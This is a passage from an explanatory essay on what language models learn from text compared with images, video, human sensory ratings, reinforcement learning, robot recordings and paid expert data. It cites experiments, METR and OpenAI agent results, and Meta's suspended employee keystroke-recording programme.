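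Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new abilities or draws out what pretraining supplied. Gandhi and colleagues take the second view, writing that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories", meaning attempts that end in a reward. The arithmetic supports them up to a point. If a model tries each problem four times, as in their experiments, and solves it with probability p on each attempt,

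chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

This is 59% for a model that succeeds one time in five, so it often has a success to learn from. If the model succeeds only one time in 1,000, the figure falls to 0.4%, and it learns nothing from almost all its attempts. Karpathy's early web agent, which pressed keys at random, had this problem. Pretraining can solve it by making sensible attempts common enough to reward.

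But amplifying existing behaviour can look much like creating a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the proof with probability 0.7²⁰, or about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model could already do each step most of the time, but a proof that was practically out of reach has become fairly easy. People could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the ability is new.

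In some settings, reinforcement learning can also create abilities without any human examples. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Go suits this approach because every game ends in a win for one side, so even games between two beginners produce plenty of rewards. By contrast, a model that started with no knowledge of mathematics and wrote random symbols would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have few rewards to learn from. Reinforcement learning is therefore not always limited to drawing out existing abilities, but for language models, pretraining still seems to supply most of the starting point.

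Practice can also give a model information that no writer supplied, but how much it can learn this way depends on how easily its answers can be checked. A computer can check thousands of sums in a second, while testing advice about fixing a dense loaf requires someone to bake another one.

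## Training experiments that add images, video and bodily ratings

Developers can also train models on images, video, or people's ratings of what they sense, in addition to text. Finished products differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show what the extra data adds, so the most useful experiments add images to an existing text model or train matched models on different mixtures of data.

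### The same models with and without images

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation. One is whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and another is whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The questions contain no pictures, so text-only models can take the test too.

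The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for a group of graduate students and 25% for guessing. The researchers also compared four text models with vision-language models, which handle both images and text, that developers had built from them:

| Text model | Score | Score of the version with vision |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion weights | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 43.0% | 45.6% |
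| Qwen2, 7 billion | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 62.3% | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 points. Images may not account for all of it, since developers also trained the vision versions further to follow instructions.

Claude did better than the students on hearing, touch, taste and smell (92% to 88%), but much worse on the questions that Yang and colleagues classed as visual (60% to 85%). The hardest of these involved turning, folding or cutting a shape in the imagination. For example, Claude said that the bottom half of a 3 opens upwards, when it opens to the left. Training on more photographs might not fix this, because the difficulty seems to be working out the result of a change. Claude helped the researchers think up questions, which may have affected its score. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

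In a second test, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for a word such as "small" was closer to its vector for "little" than to its vector for "big". The text-only model BERT did best, with 72%, while a version of BERT with vision scored 64%. This test is weaker evidence about sensory knowledge, because opposites occur in similar sentences. Both "wet" and "dry" can describe a towel, for example, so their vectors may be similar even in a model that can tell the words apart when asked.

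### Training on people's ratings

Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on some of their questions, which raised its score on the rest from 58% to 79%. The model could have learned something about the senses, or only how to answer questions of this kind.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested this by training three copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy learned English sensorimotor norms for 2,358 words on all 11 scales. Another learned Dutch ratings for translations of those words, on the six sensory scales only. The last learned to answer 800 of Yang and colleagues' questions. The researchers then had the models rate 1,572 other words, and used similarity analysis to compare which words the models and people treated as alike:

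| Training | Agreement on English words | Agreement on Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The gain carried over well from one language to the other. The test words in one language were not translations of training words in the other, so memorizing the ratings can't explain the gain. The training data for the Dutch copy included no ratings of movement, but the copy's agreement with people on the movement scales still rose from 0.105 to 0.345.

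Training the model to answer questions helped much less. Its agreement with people on movement rose only to 0.14, and on five of the 11 scales its ratings matched people's no better than before.

Wu and colleagues see the ratings as a cheap way to narrow the gap between models and people with bodies, but the training supplied only numbers that people had written down, not sensations. Before training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight also had a surprisingly low correlation with people's, at −0.08. Several models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested in 2026 exceeded 0.8 across the sensory scales without this training. The ratings may therefore have mainly taught GPT-4o-mini how people use the scale, letting it apply knowledge it already had. That would explain why the improvement carried over easily to other languages, and why practice at answering questions did little to improve the model's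 ratings.

### When pictures help with words

Pictures can help a model learn words when it has very little text. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned images, and others on the captions alone. In one version, they split each caption into separate words and paired each word with the image. A model could then learn "dough" from the images paired with it, but not from the surrounding words.

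With little data, models trained on pictures and captions were better than caption-only models at judging which words are related and at predicting features, such as that apples are edible. They were worse at grammatical categories and at relations such as opposites. By 50 million tokens, the caption-only models had caught up or moved ahead even on the tests where pictures had helped. Fifty million tokens is about 32 million words, fewer than many children hear by the age of 12.

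Giving a model the picture and the whole caption together brought little or no improvement over captions alone. Zhuang and colleagues found that the models learned partly different things from pictures and text, so they attribute the lack of a larger gain to training methods that fail to combine the two. Their text-only models had an unusual advantage because they learned from descriptions of pictures, and ordinary web text contains much less information about what things look like.

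### What text teaches a model about seeing

Text can also prepare a model to use pictures it gets later. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on different kinds of text in more than 100 experiments. They then connected each model to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, and trained it to answer questions about images. The visual training was the same within each comparison, so differences in the final scores came from the text.

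Most of these models had 3 billion weights and had trained on 30 billion tokens. Their visual scores improved as the share of text involving code, mathematics or scientific reasoning rose, up to about 75%. Small amounts of text about how things look were useful, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture was about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

Average scores across the mixtures in this search ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%. But in a larger test, with models of 7 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens each, a mixture with more reasoning again scored higher than one chosen for language tasks, 38.6% to 37.3%.

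Reasoning text helped with visual reasoning with all three image encoders the researchers tested. Recognising objects and reading text in images depended more on the encoder and the visual training. When the researchers removed training questions about perception, scores fell most on reading text and charts, and on general questions about images.

These results show that a model can learn a good deal from text that helps it interpret a picture of a loaf, but not that it could recognise a loaf without any training on images. Han and colleagues used a million captioned images to connect the image encoder to the language model, then trained on about 2 million examples with images and instructions. Their experiment is very different from testing whether Bender and Koller's octopus could find a coconut if given only a camera. They also found that models can answer some visual questions using language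 alone, so part of the benefit of learning from text may be better guessing.

### Learning from text and video together

When researchers add vision to an already trained language model, it is hard to tell what the model learned from the visual data and what it had learned before. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models from scratch on both text and visual data. The team came from Meta and New York University, and its senior researchers included LeCun.

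For text, their models learned to predict the next token as usual. For pictures and video frames, the researchers mixed random noise into the vectors that represent an image, and the model learned to work out what to change to recover the original. Training reduced both errors at once:

total loss = text loss + 3 × image loss

The baseline model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text. The others trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual material. Tong and colleagues measured language ability with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. In the bread recipe, an average loss of 0.92 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens each time.

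Adding video without any words gave slightly better perplexity on web text than training on text alone. Adding captioned images gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures. On a separate collection of Meta's internal notes, all the visual mixtures did slightly worse than text alone. Tong and colleagues suspect that captions worsen perplexity because their language differs from ordinary text. Results from three sets of captions fit this explanation, since those less like web text worsened perplexity more, but three sets is a small sample.

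Training on both text and images helped the models more with images than with text. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved the pictures they generated. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

Perplexity is a poor test of whether video teaches a model what writers leave out, because knowing what the world is like doesn't always help a model predict what people write about it, as with the green bananas. The results are good evidence that training on video doesn't have to harm a model's language, but they don't show how much the video taught the model about the world. A better test would ask both the text-only baseline and the model trained on video questions like Yang and colleagues'.

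The models also used an image encoder pretrained on images and text, so they weren't trained entirely from scratch. But models that received raw pixels instead had slightly better text perplexity, so the encoder doesn't explain why the models kept their language ability.

### How much visual data a model needs

Tong and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to find the best balance between the number of weights and the amount of data. As computing increases, the best amount of data grows like this:

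text tokens ∝ computing^0.53

visual tokens ∝ computing^0.63

With ten times the computing power, a developer would want 3.4 times as much text and 4.3 times as much visual data. If a model grew from 1 billion to 100 billion weights, the amount of visual data it needed relative to text would increase by a factor of 14. If it grew from 1 billion to a trillion, the factor would be 51. Both factors extend the trend far beyond the size of the models in the experiments.

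The gap was smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In these models, the powers were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for visual data. The results are consistent with LeCun's view that learning from vision takes a lot of data, though that may be partly because each frame adds little information.

### An improvement that wasn't about the world

Training on images sometimes improves a text task without teaching the model anything new about the world. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about written lists of coloured shapes. For example, it might read that there is a red circle and a green triangle, and that the circle is item A, then have to say which item is red. The model scored 100% on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones.

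The researchers then trained the model on pictures of the shapes, and later on a mixture of pictures and text, still with no more than eight shapes. Its score on longer written lists rose to 69.5%. The model had previously relied on a word's position in the list. That shortcut didn't work with pictures, so the model learned to match the colour itself, and it kept doing so when given text again. Putting filler between the words in a text-only version raised the score only to 57.5%, so the wider spread of positions explains only part of the gain.

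Buzeta and colleagues found a similar difference in a larger pair of models. Qwen3 8B scored 62.6% on a text-only retrieval task, and its vision version scored 76.0%. Other language skills may not change. According to *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), training two vision-language models to make better use of images changed their MMLU and GSM8K scores by less than half a point.

### Why pictures may add so little

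Captions often leave out how many objects a photo shows, and this reporting bias may be one reason vision-language models count poorly. A model can match the caption "my cats" to a photo of six cats without counting them. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by giving one such model, LLaVA-1.5, further training on about 26,000 examples. With the usual mixture, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 50.7%. When 39% of the examples involved counting, it reached 54.4%. The counting examples also had different pictures, so the wording may not explain all of the improvement. In another of their tests, a model trained with captions translated from other languages did worse on counting, position and time than one trained only on English captions. This suggests that people who write in different languages leave out many of the same things.

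Still pictures also lack movement and force. A photo of a baker kneading doesn't show how hard the baker is pushing or what the dough does next. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is partly why vision added so little in their comparison, but they didn't train a model on video. Tong and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Raw video helped their models predict the results of movement more than captioned images did. But they used only one video frame per second, which misses most of a quick movement. Their data also included no measurements of touch or force.

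Images may also be added too late in training, after a language model has learned patterns that are hard to change. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, varied when images entered training while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Models trained on images from the start kept more of their language ability, while models given images later became better at predicting captions. The advantage of adding images late shrank as models grew, and better caption prediction didn't lead to better scores on visual tests.

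Tong and colleagues also estimated how much ordinary text helps a model predict captions. A million tokens of text helped about as much as 13,000 tokens of captions. When the model was predicting web pages with pictures among the paragraphs, a text token helped slightly more than a token from those pages. This supports their suspicion that the odd style of captions, more than the pictures, separates captioned images from ordinary text.

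Liew and colleagues therefore show that timing matters, but not that early pictures give a model more of the knowledge missing from text. Of the three explanations for Yang and colleagues' result, the late arrival of pictures has the weakest support. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same text and pictures, adding the pictures early for one and late for the other, and asking both about elbows and frying fish.

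### Watching and acting

Passive video shows what happened, while data gathered by acting also records the action that caused it. Tong and colleagues compared the two using recordings from robots' cameras. In each example, the model received four frames and a movement written as numbers, and had to predict the view after the movement. The researchers then used these predictions to plan routes and measured how far they were from the correct ones.

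Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of these robot recordings improved the routes more than doubling the recordings did. Text and captioned images also helped. Another experiment fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of robot recordings. Performance levelled off at about 1%, or 2 billion tokens. For this task, then, a model can learn most of what it needs from video, and a small amount of action data is enough to connect movements with their results.

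Video may reveal less about kneading than about a camera's movement through a room. The changing view shows much of the camera's movement, but two bakers can look alike on film while one presses much harder. The robot recordings were also finished before training began, so the model could not try movements whose results it couldn't yet predict, as an infant does when dropping toys from a high chair.

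## What systems in use show

The AI systems people use at work are far more capable than the small models in most training experiments. The data their developers pay to collect also shows what those developers think text lacks.

### Results that a computer can check

AI systems do best where people write their results down and someone can check them easily. The July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture illustrates this. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which use addition and multiplication to calculate a new point from a given one. It holds that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place would disprove the conjecture. Mathematicians had failed to find one for decades, but a computer can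 check a proposed example in seconds by multiplying out the formulas.

Software is similar, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a nonprofit that times skilled people on a large set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

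Agents do less well on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents, which are models that do jobs by using a computer. In October the agents finished, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The web has plenty of code, so a general lack of examples can't explain that failure rate. But this code has to fit OpenAI's own machines and software, which no public page describes in full. The work may also just be harder.

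The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks mislead people because their designers choose tasks that a computer can mark. His article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares OpenAI's internal figures with a projection of METR's measure. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times what OpenAI found. The projection converts scores from a different index, so the factor of 33 isn't METR's own measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that employees may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

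None of this measures what a model can learn from web text alone, because these systems were also trained with reinforcement learning and on purpose-made data. They also use tools while they work, so an agent that writes a program can run it, get an error message and fix the mistake.

Software can't show how much models gain from text and how much from practice, because they had plenty of both. Sarah O'Connor, a *Financial Times* columnist, makes this point in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026). Code is testable, and programmers had already filled public forums such as Stack Overflow with questions and answers. Philosophy is a better test case. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).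 Philosophers have written arguments, objections and replies for more than two thousand years, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the cause. A shortage of ways to check answers is more plausible, although assessing the models' scores depends on human judgement, which may favour human scorers.

METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So judgement is improving too, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

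### Robots and the hours they lack

Robots are much further behind. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel interviewed Levine, the Berkeley roboticist who called language models a crude copy of human thinking. Levine said in 2025 that the robots at his company, Physical Intelligence, could fold laundry and try to clean the kitchen in an unfamiliar home. He called this the very beginning. He wants a robot that can take one instruction about meals, laundry and shopping and then run a household for six months, and his median estimate for that was five years. In July 2026 LeCun told an audience in Paris that there were still no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere a person can. Driverless taxis do carry passengers, but only in certain places.

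The usual explanation is a lack of data. Ken Goldberg, another Berkeley roboticist, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years, or 877 million hours, to read the text that a large language model trains on. He called the difference between that amount and the data robots have a "100,000-year data gap". A thousand people operating robots for 2,000 hours a year each would need about 440 years to record that many hours, whereas a million robots working 20 hours a day would need 44 days. Goldberg therefore wants engineers to use conventional methods to get robots doing useful jobs soon, so that they collect data as they work.

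The comparison treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of moving, but nobody knows how many hours of one should count as an hour of the other. Text covers subjects such as law, chemistry and celebrity gossip, which a robot that washes dishes mostly doesn't need.

Most robot data has to be made on purpose. Typically, an operator moves a pair of controllers and the robot's arms copy the movement, while a computer records the camera images and joint positions many times a second. A model then learns to predict the operator's next movement from the images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt". This is imitation, as in pretraining, but of movements instead of words. Some companies instead film people doing chores or give them gloves with sensors. Film is cheap but doesn't record force, and the gloves record the movements of human hands, which are not shaped like a robot's.

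Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, from April 2025, performed surprisingly well with few hours of the most relevant data. About 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other kinds of robots, laboratory tasks and web data.

Levine told Patel that once the model was good enough, people could also improve it by standing next to the robot and telling it what to do, such as pick up the cup, then put the cup in the sink, then put the dish in the sink. The robot could already make each of these movements, and it learned from the instructions which one should come next. Each instruction also matched what the robot was looking at, unlike most of what infants hear.

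### What a language model gives a robot

Developers usually build a robot's model on top of one trained on web text and pictures. Levine thinks this gives the robot common sense, the ability to make reasonable guesses about what might happen without suffering the consequences first. For example, a model trained on text about slippery floors can predict that someone who ignores the warning sign might fall. He said that five years earlier, roboticists had basically no idea how to do this.

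Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, provides some evidence that web data can help robots handle unfamiliar situations. Its developers took models already trained on web text and images and trained them to produce robot movements as well. RT-2 succeeded at 62% of tasks involving unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier system that had learned mainly from robot recordings. RT-2 was also much larger, and its web data included pictures, so the improvement can't be attributed to text alone. The web data made RT-2 better at choosing which object to move, but it could still make only the kinds of movement that its robot recordings contained.

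### A bet on prediction without words

LeCun thinks developers are starting from the wrong place. He left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds "world models", which predict what will happen in the physical world. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he raised about a billion dollars in AMI's first funding round. He bases this view partly on his estimate of how much a young child sees and partly on a problem with predicting video.

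Suppose a ball rolls behind a post and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. A model has to predict the brightness of one pixel on the left, which will be 1 if the ball appears there and 0 otherwise. If training penalises the square of the error, the average penalty for a guess g is:

average error = ½ × g² + ½ × (1 − g)²

If a ball is equally likely to go left or right, a pixel on the left has an equal chance of being 1 (ball) or 0 (no ball). Guessing 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing ½ gives 0.25, the lowest possible value. The same is true on the right, so the best prediction is a grey smudge on both sides, although the ball will only be on one of them, and over a whole frame the model produces a blur.

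AMI uses an approach called JEPA, which LeCun developed at Meta. One network turns the part of a video that the model can see into a vector and does the same for the part that is missing. A second network predicts the missing part's vector from the first one:

loss = (distance between predicted and actual vector)²

The model does not have to generate pixels, so when a bottle falls, its vectors can represent the fall and leave out the path of every droplet. A network could reach zero loss without learning anything by giving every scene the same vector, so designers have to add safeguards to prevent this.

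LeCun told the Paris audience that AMI's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. The Next Web gives no test scores, so it is hard to compare them with other models. The best published evidence comes from his time at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), he and his colleagues trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then control robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, though it often failed. This fits Tong and colleagues' finding that a model can learn a lot from a little action data if it has trained on enough video. It also shows that a machine can learn some physical skills without text, though researchers had to specify V-JEPA 2's goals with pictures.

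The absence of household robots is weak evidence that language models don't understand the physical world, though LeCun presents it as proof. Nobody has built a household robot from a video model either, and both approaches face expensive hardware and a shortage of recordings of touch and force. A fairer test would give a language model and a video model the same robot and recordings, then compare how they handle objects neither has seen. LeCun expects world models to be used first in industry, to control factories and engines, where the results may be weak evidence about whether a robot can clear a table.

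### Paying people to write down what they know

AI developers can get training data on office work by hiring people who know how to do it. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than four million dollars a day, or around 1.5 billion dollars a year. Companies would probably not spend this much if the same material were free online.

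Much of this work consists of writing problems and the rubrics, or checklists, used to mark answers to them. A doctor might describe a patient, then award two points for ordering a blood test and take away five for a dangerous drug. A program can use the rubric to score thousands of attempts, which makes the doctor's judgement usable for reinforcement learning. But the rubric contains only what the doctor thought to include. If doctors are like the surgeons who left out most of the decisions when teaching an operation, a model could get full marks and still miss things that any experienced doctor would do.

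The investment firm Bridgewater tried both explaining and demonstrating to get a model to pick out what might matter to its investments from news stories and financial documents. According to O'Connor's column in The Straits Times, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT got this right only about half the time, and better instructions didn't help. Bridgewater then used its experts and its own data to train a smaller, cheaper model, which was right about 85% of the time. The firm's team concluded that "the judgments that matter most are often the hardest to articulate."

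The improvement is large, but it has several possible explanations. Some of what the model learned may have been skill that experts can't put into words. Some may have been the firm's own preferences, which an experienced investor from another company would also have got wrong at first. The experts might also have written better instructions if a trained interviewer had questioned them. A model trained to agree with Bridgewater's experts will also copy their mistakes, so 85% accuracy doesn't mean that anyone made more money.

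Experts can also refuse to cooperate. O'Connor's column compares these projects with those of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an engineer who sent managers with stopwatches onto American factory floors in the early twentieth century to record what workers knew. The managers then told workers exactly how to do each job and how long to take, and some workers went on strike. O'Connor thinks today's employers need more cooperation than Taylor did, because managers can't time a judgement by watching someone work.

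### Recording people at their computers

In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to collect data for its AI models. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta said in an internal announcement that models were good at research and coding but lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, quotes the company as saying that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Meta also said it would not use the data for anything else.

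Employees could not opt out at first. They worried that the program would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some thought they were training their replacements. Meta had just cut 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people (The Straits Times, *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy*, 2026), and had drafted elite engineers into labelling data (Stan, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, 2026). More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the recording. In early June Meta let people pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, which didn't satisfy the petitioners.

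A Meta engineer then discovered that people across the company could open the recorded data, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the suspension on 22 June, and the programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said it had not cancelled the programme and would make it optional if it returned, but has not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings. Fears of replacement may have been premature. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) describes a plan that would have eliminated thousands of jobs, which Meta reportedly dropped because the AI wasn't good enough.

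Had the programme continued, it would have given Meta something that web text rarely contains. Suppose a program records a clerk's screen, keystrokes and mouse while the clerk deals with an invoice:

| Time | What the program records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Opens an invoice for $4,800 | This supplier usually charges $2,400 |
| 10:03 | Opens last month's invoice and closes it | The supplier may have billed twice |
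| 10:04 | Types "approved", then deletes it | A colleague had trouble with this supplier in March |
| 10:09 | Sends the invoice to a manager | The clerk spent five minutes asking that colleague |

The recording shows every action in order, along with the deleted "approved" and the long pause, which the clerk would leave out of a written account of the job. In that respect it is closer to a draft than to a finished page. But it doesn't show the clerk's reasons, so a model trained only on the actions might infer that clerks send all invoices over $4,000 to a manager.

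With enough recordings, a model could work out some of the reasons. If clerks approve a $9,000 invoice from a supplier that always charges $9,000, the rule about $4,000 must be wrong. Working out how pupils multiply from their mistakes takes the same kind of inference. But the model won't recover the conversation with the colleague unless it left some trace on a computer. Asking the clerk would be quicker, and the clerk could probably explain most of this. A company that combined recordings with interviews would get the steps people forget to mention and the reasons a recording can't show.

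### Learning a job from its results

A model may not need to copy how people think. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent can learn a job by doing it and seeing what happens. Meta's examples fit this view fairly well. A developer can ask an agent to choose "France" from a dropdown menu in a copy of an office program, then check the result with a few lines of code. The agent can practise this a million times without watching anyone use a mouse. Unlike Karpathy's early web agent, a current agent starts with a language model that already contains knowledge of menus.

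Training a model on results can also correct people's mistakes. If clerks wrongly distrust a supplier, a model trained on recordings of their work will reproduce the mistake. A model that learns from which invoices later turned out to be false could do better than the clerks.

Levine makes a similar argument for robots. When a robot folds a T-shirt badly, anyone can see it and the robot can try again, whereas a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. But robots practise in real time, and some of their mistakes cause damage, such as broken dishes.

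The approach works less well when results are slow or depend heavily on luck. Suppose a model's investment decisions are right 55% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The number of independent decisions needed for an 80% chance of telling skill from luck, by the usual statistical standard, is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 784

At one decision a week, that takes 15 years. Developers could test the model on old news, but its training data may include what happened next. They could also test many decisions at once, but investments tend to rise and fall together, so a thousand decisions made in the same month provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones. An analyst can judge in a minute whether a news story looks important. These judgments will sometimes be wrong, but Bridgewater could train its model on them without waiting for the market.
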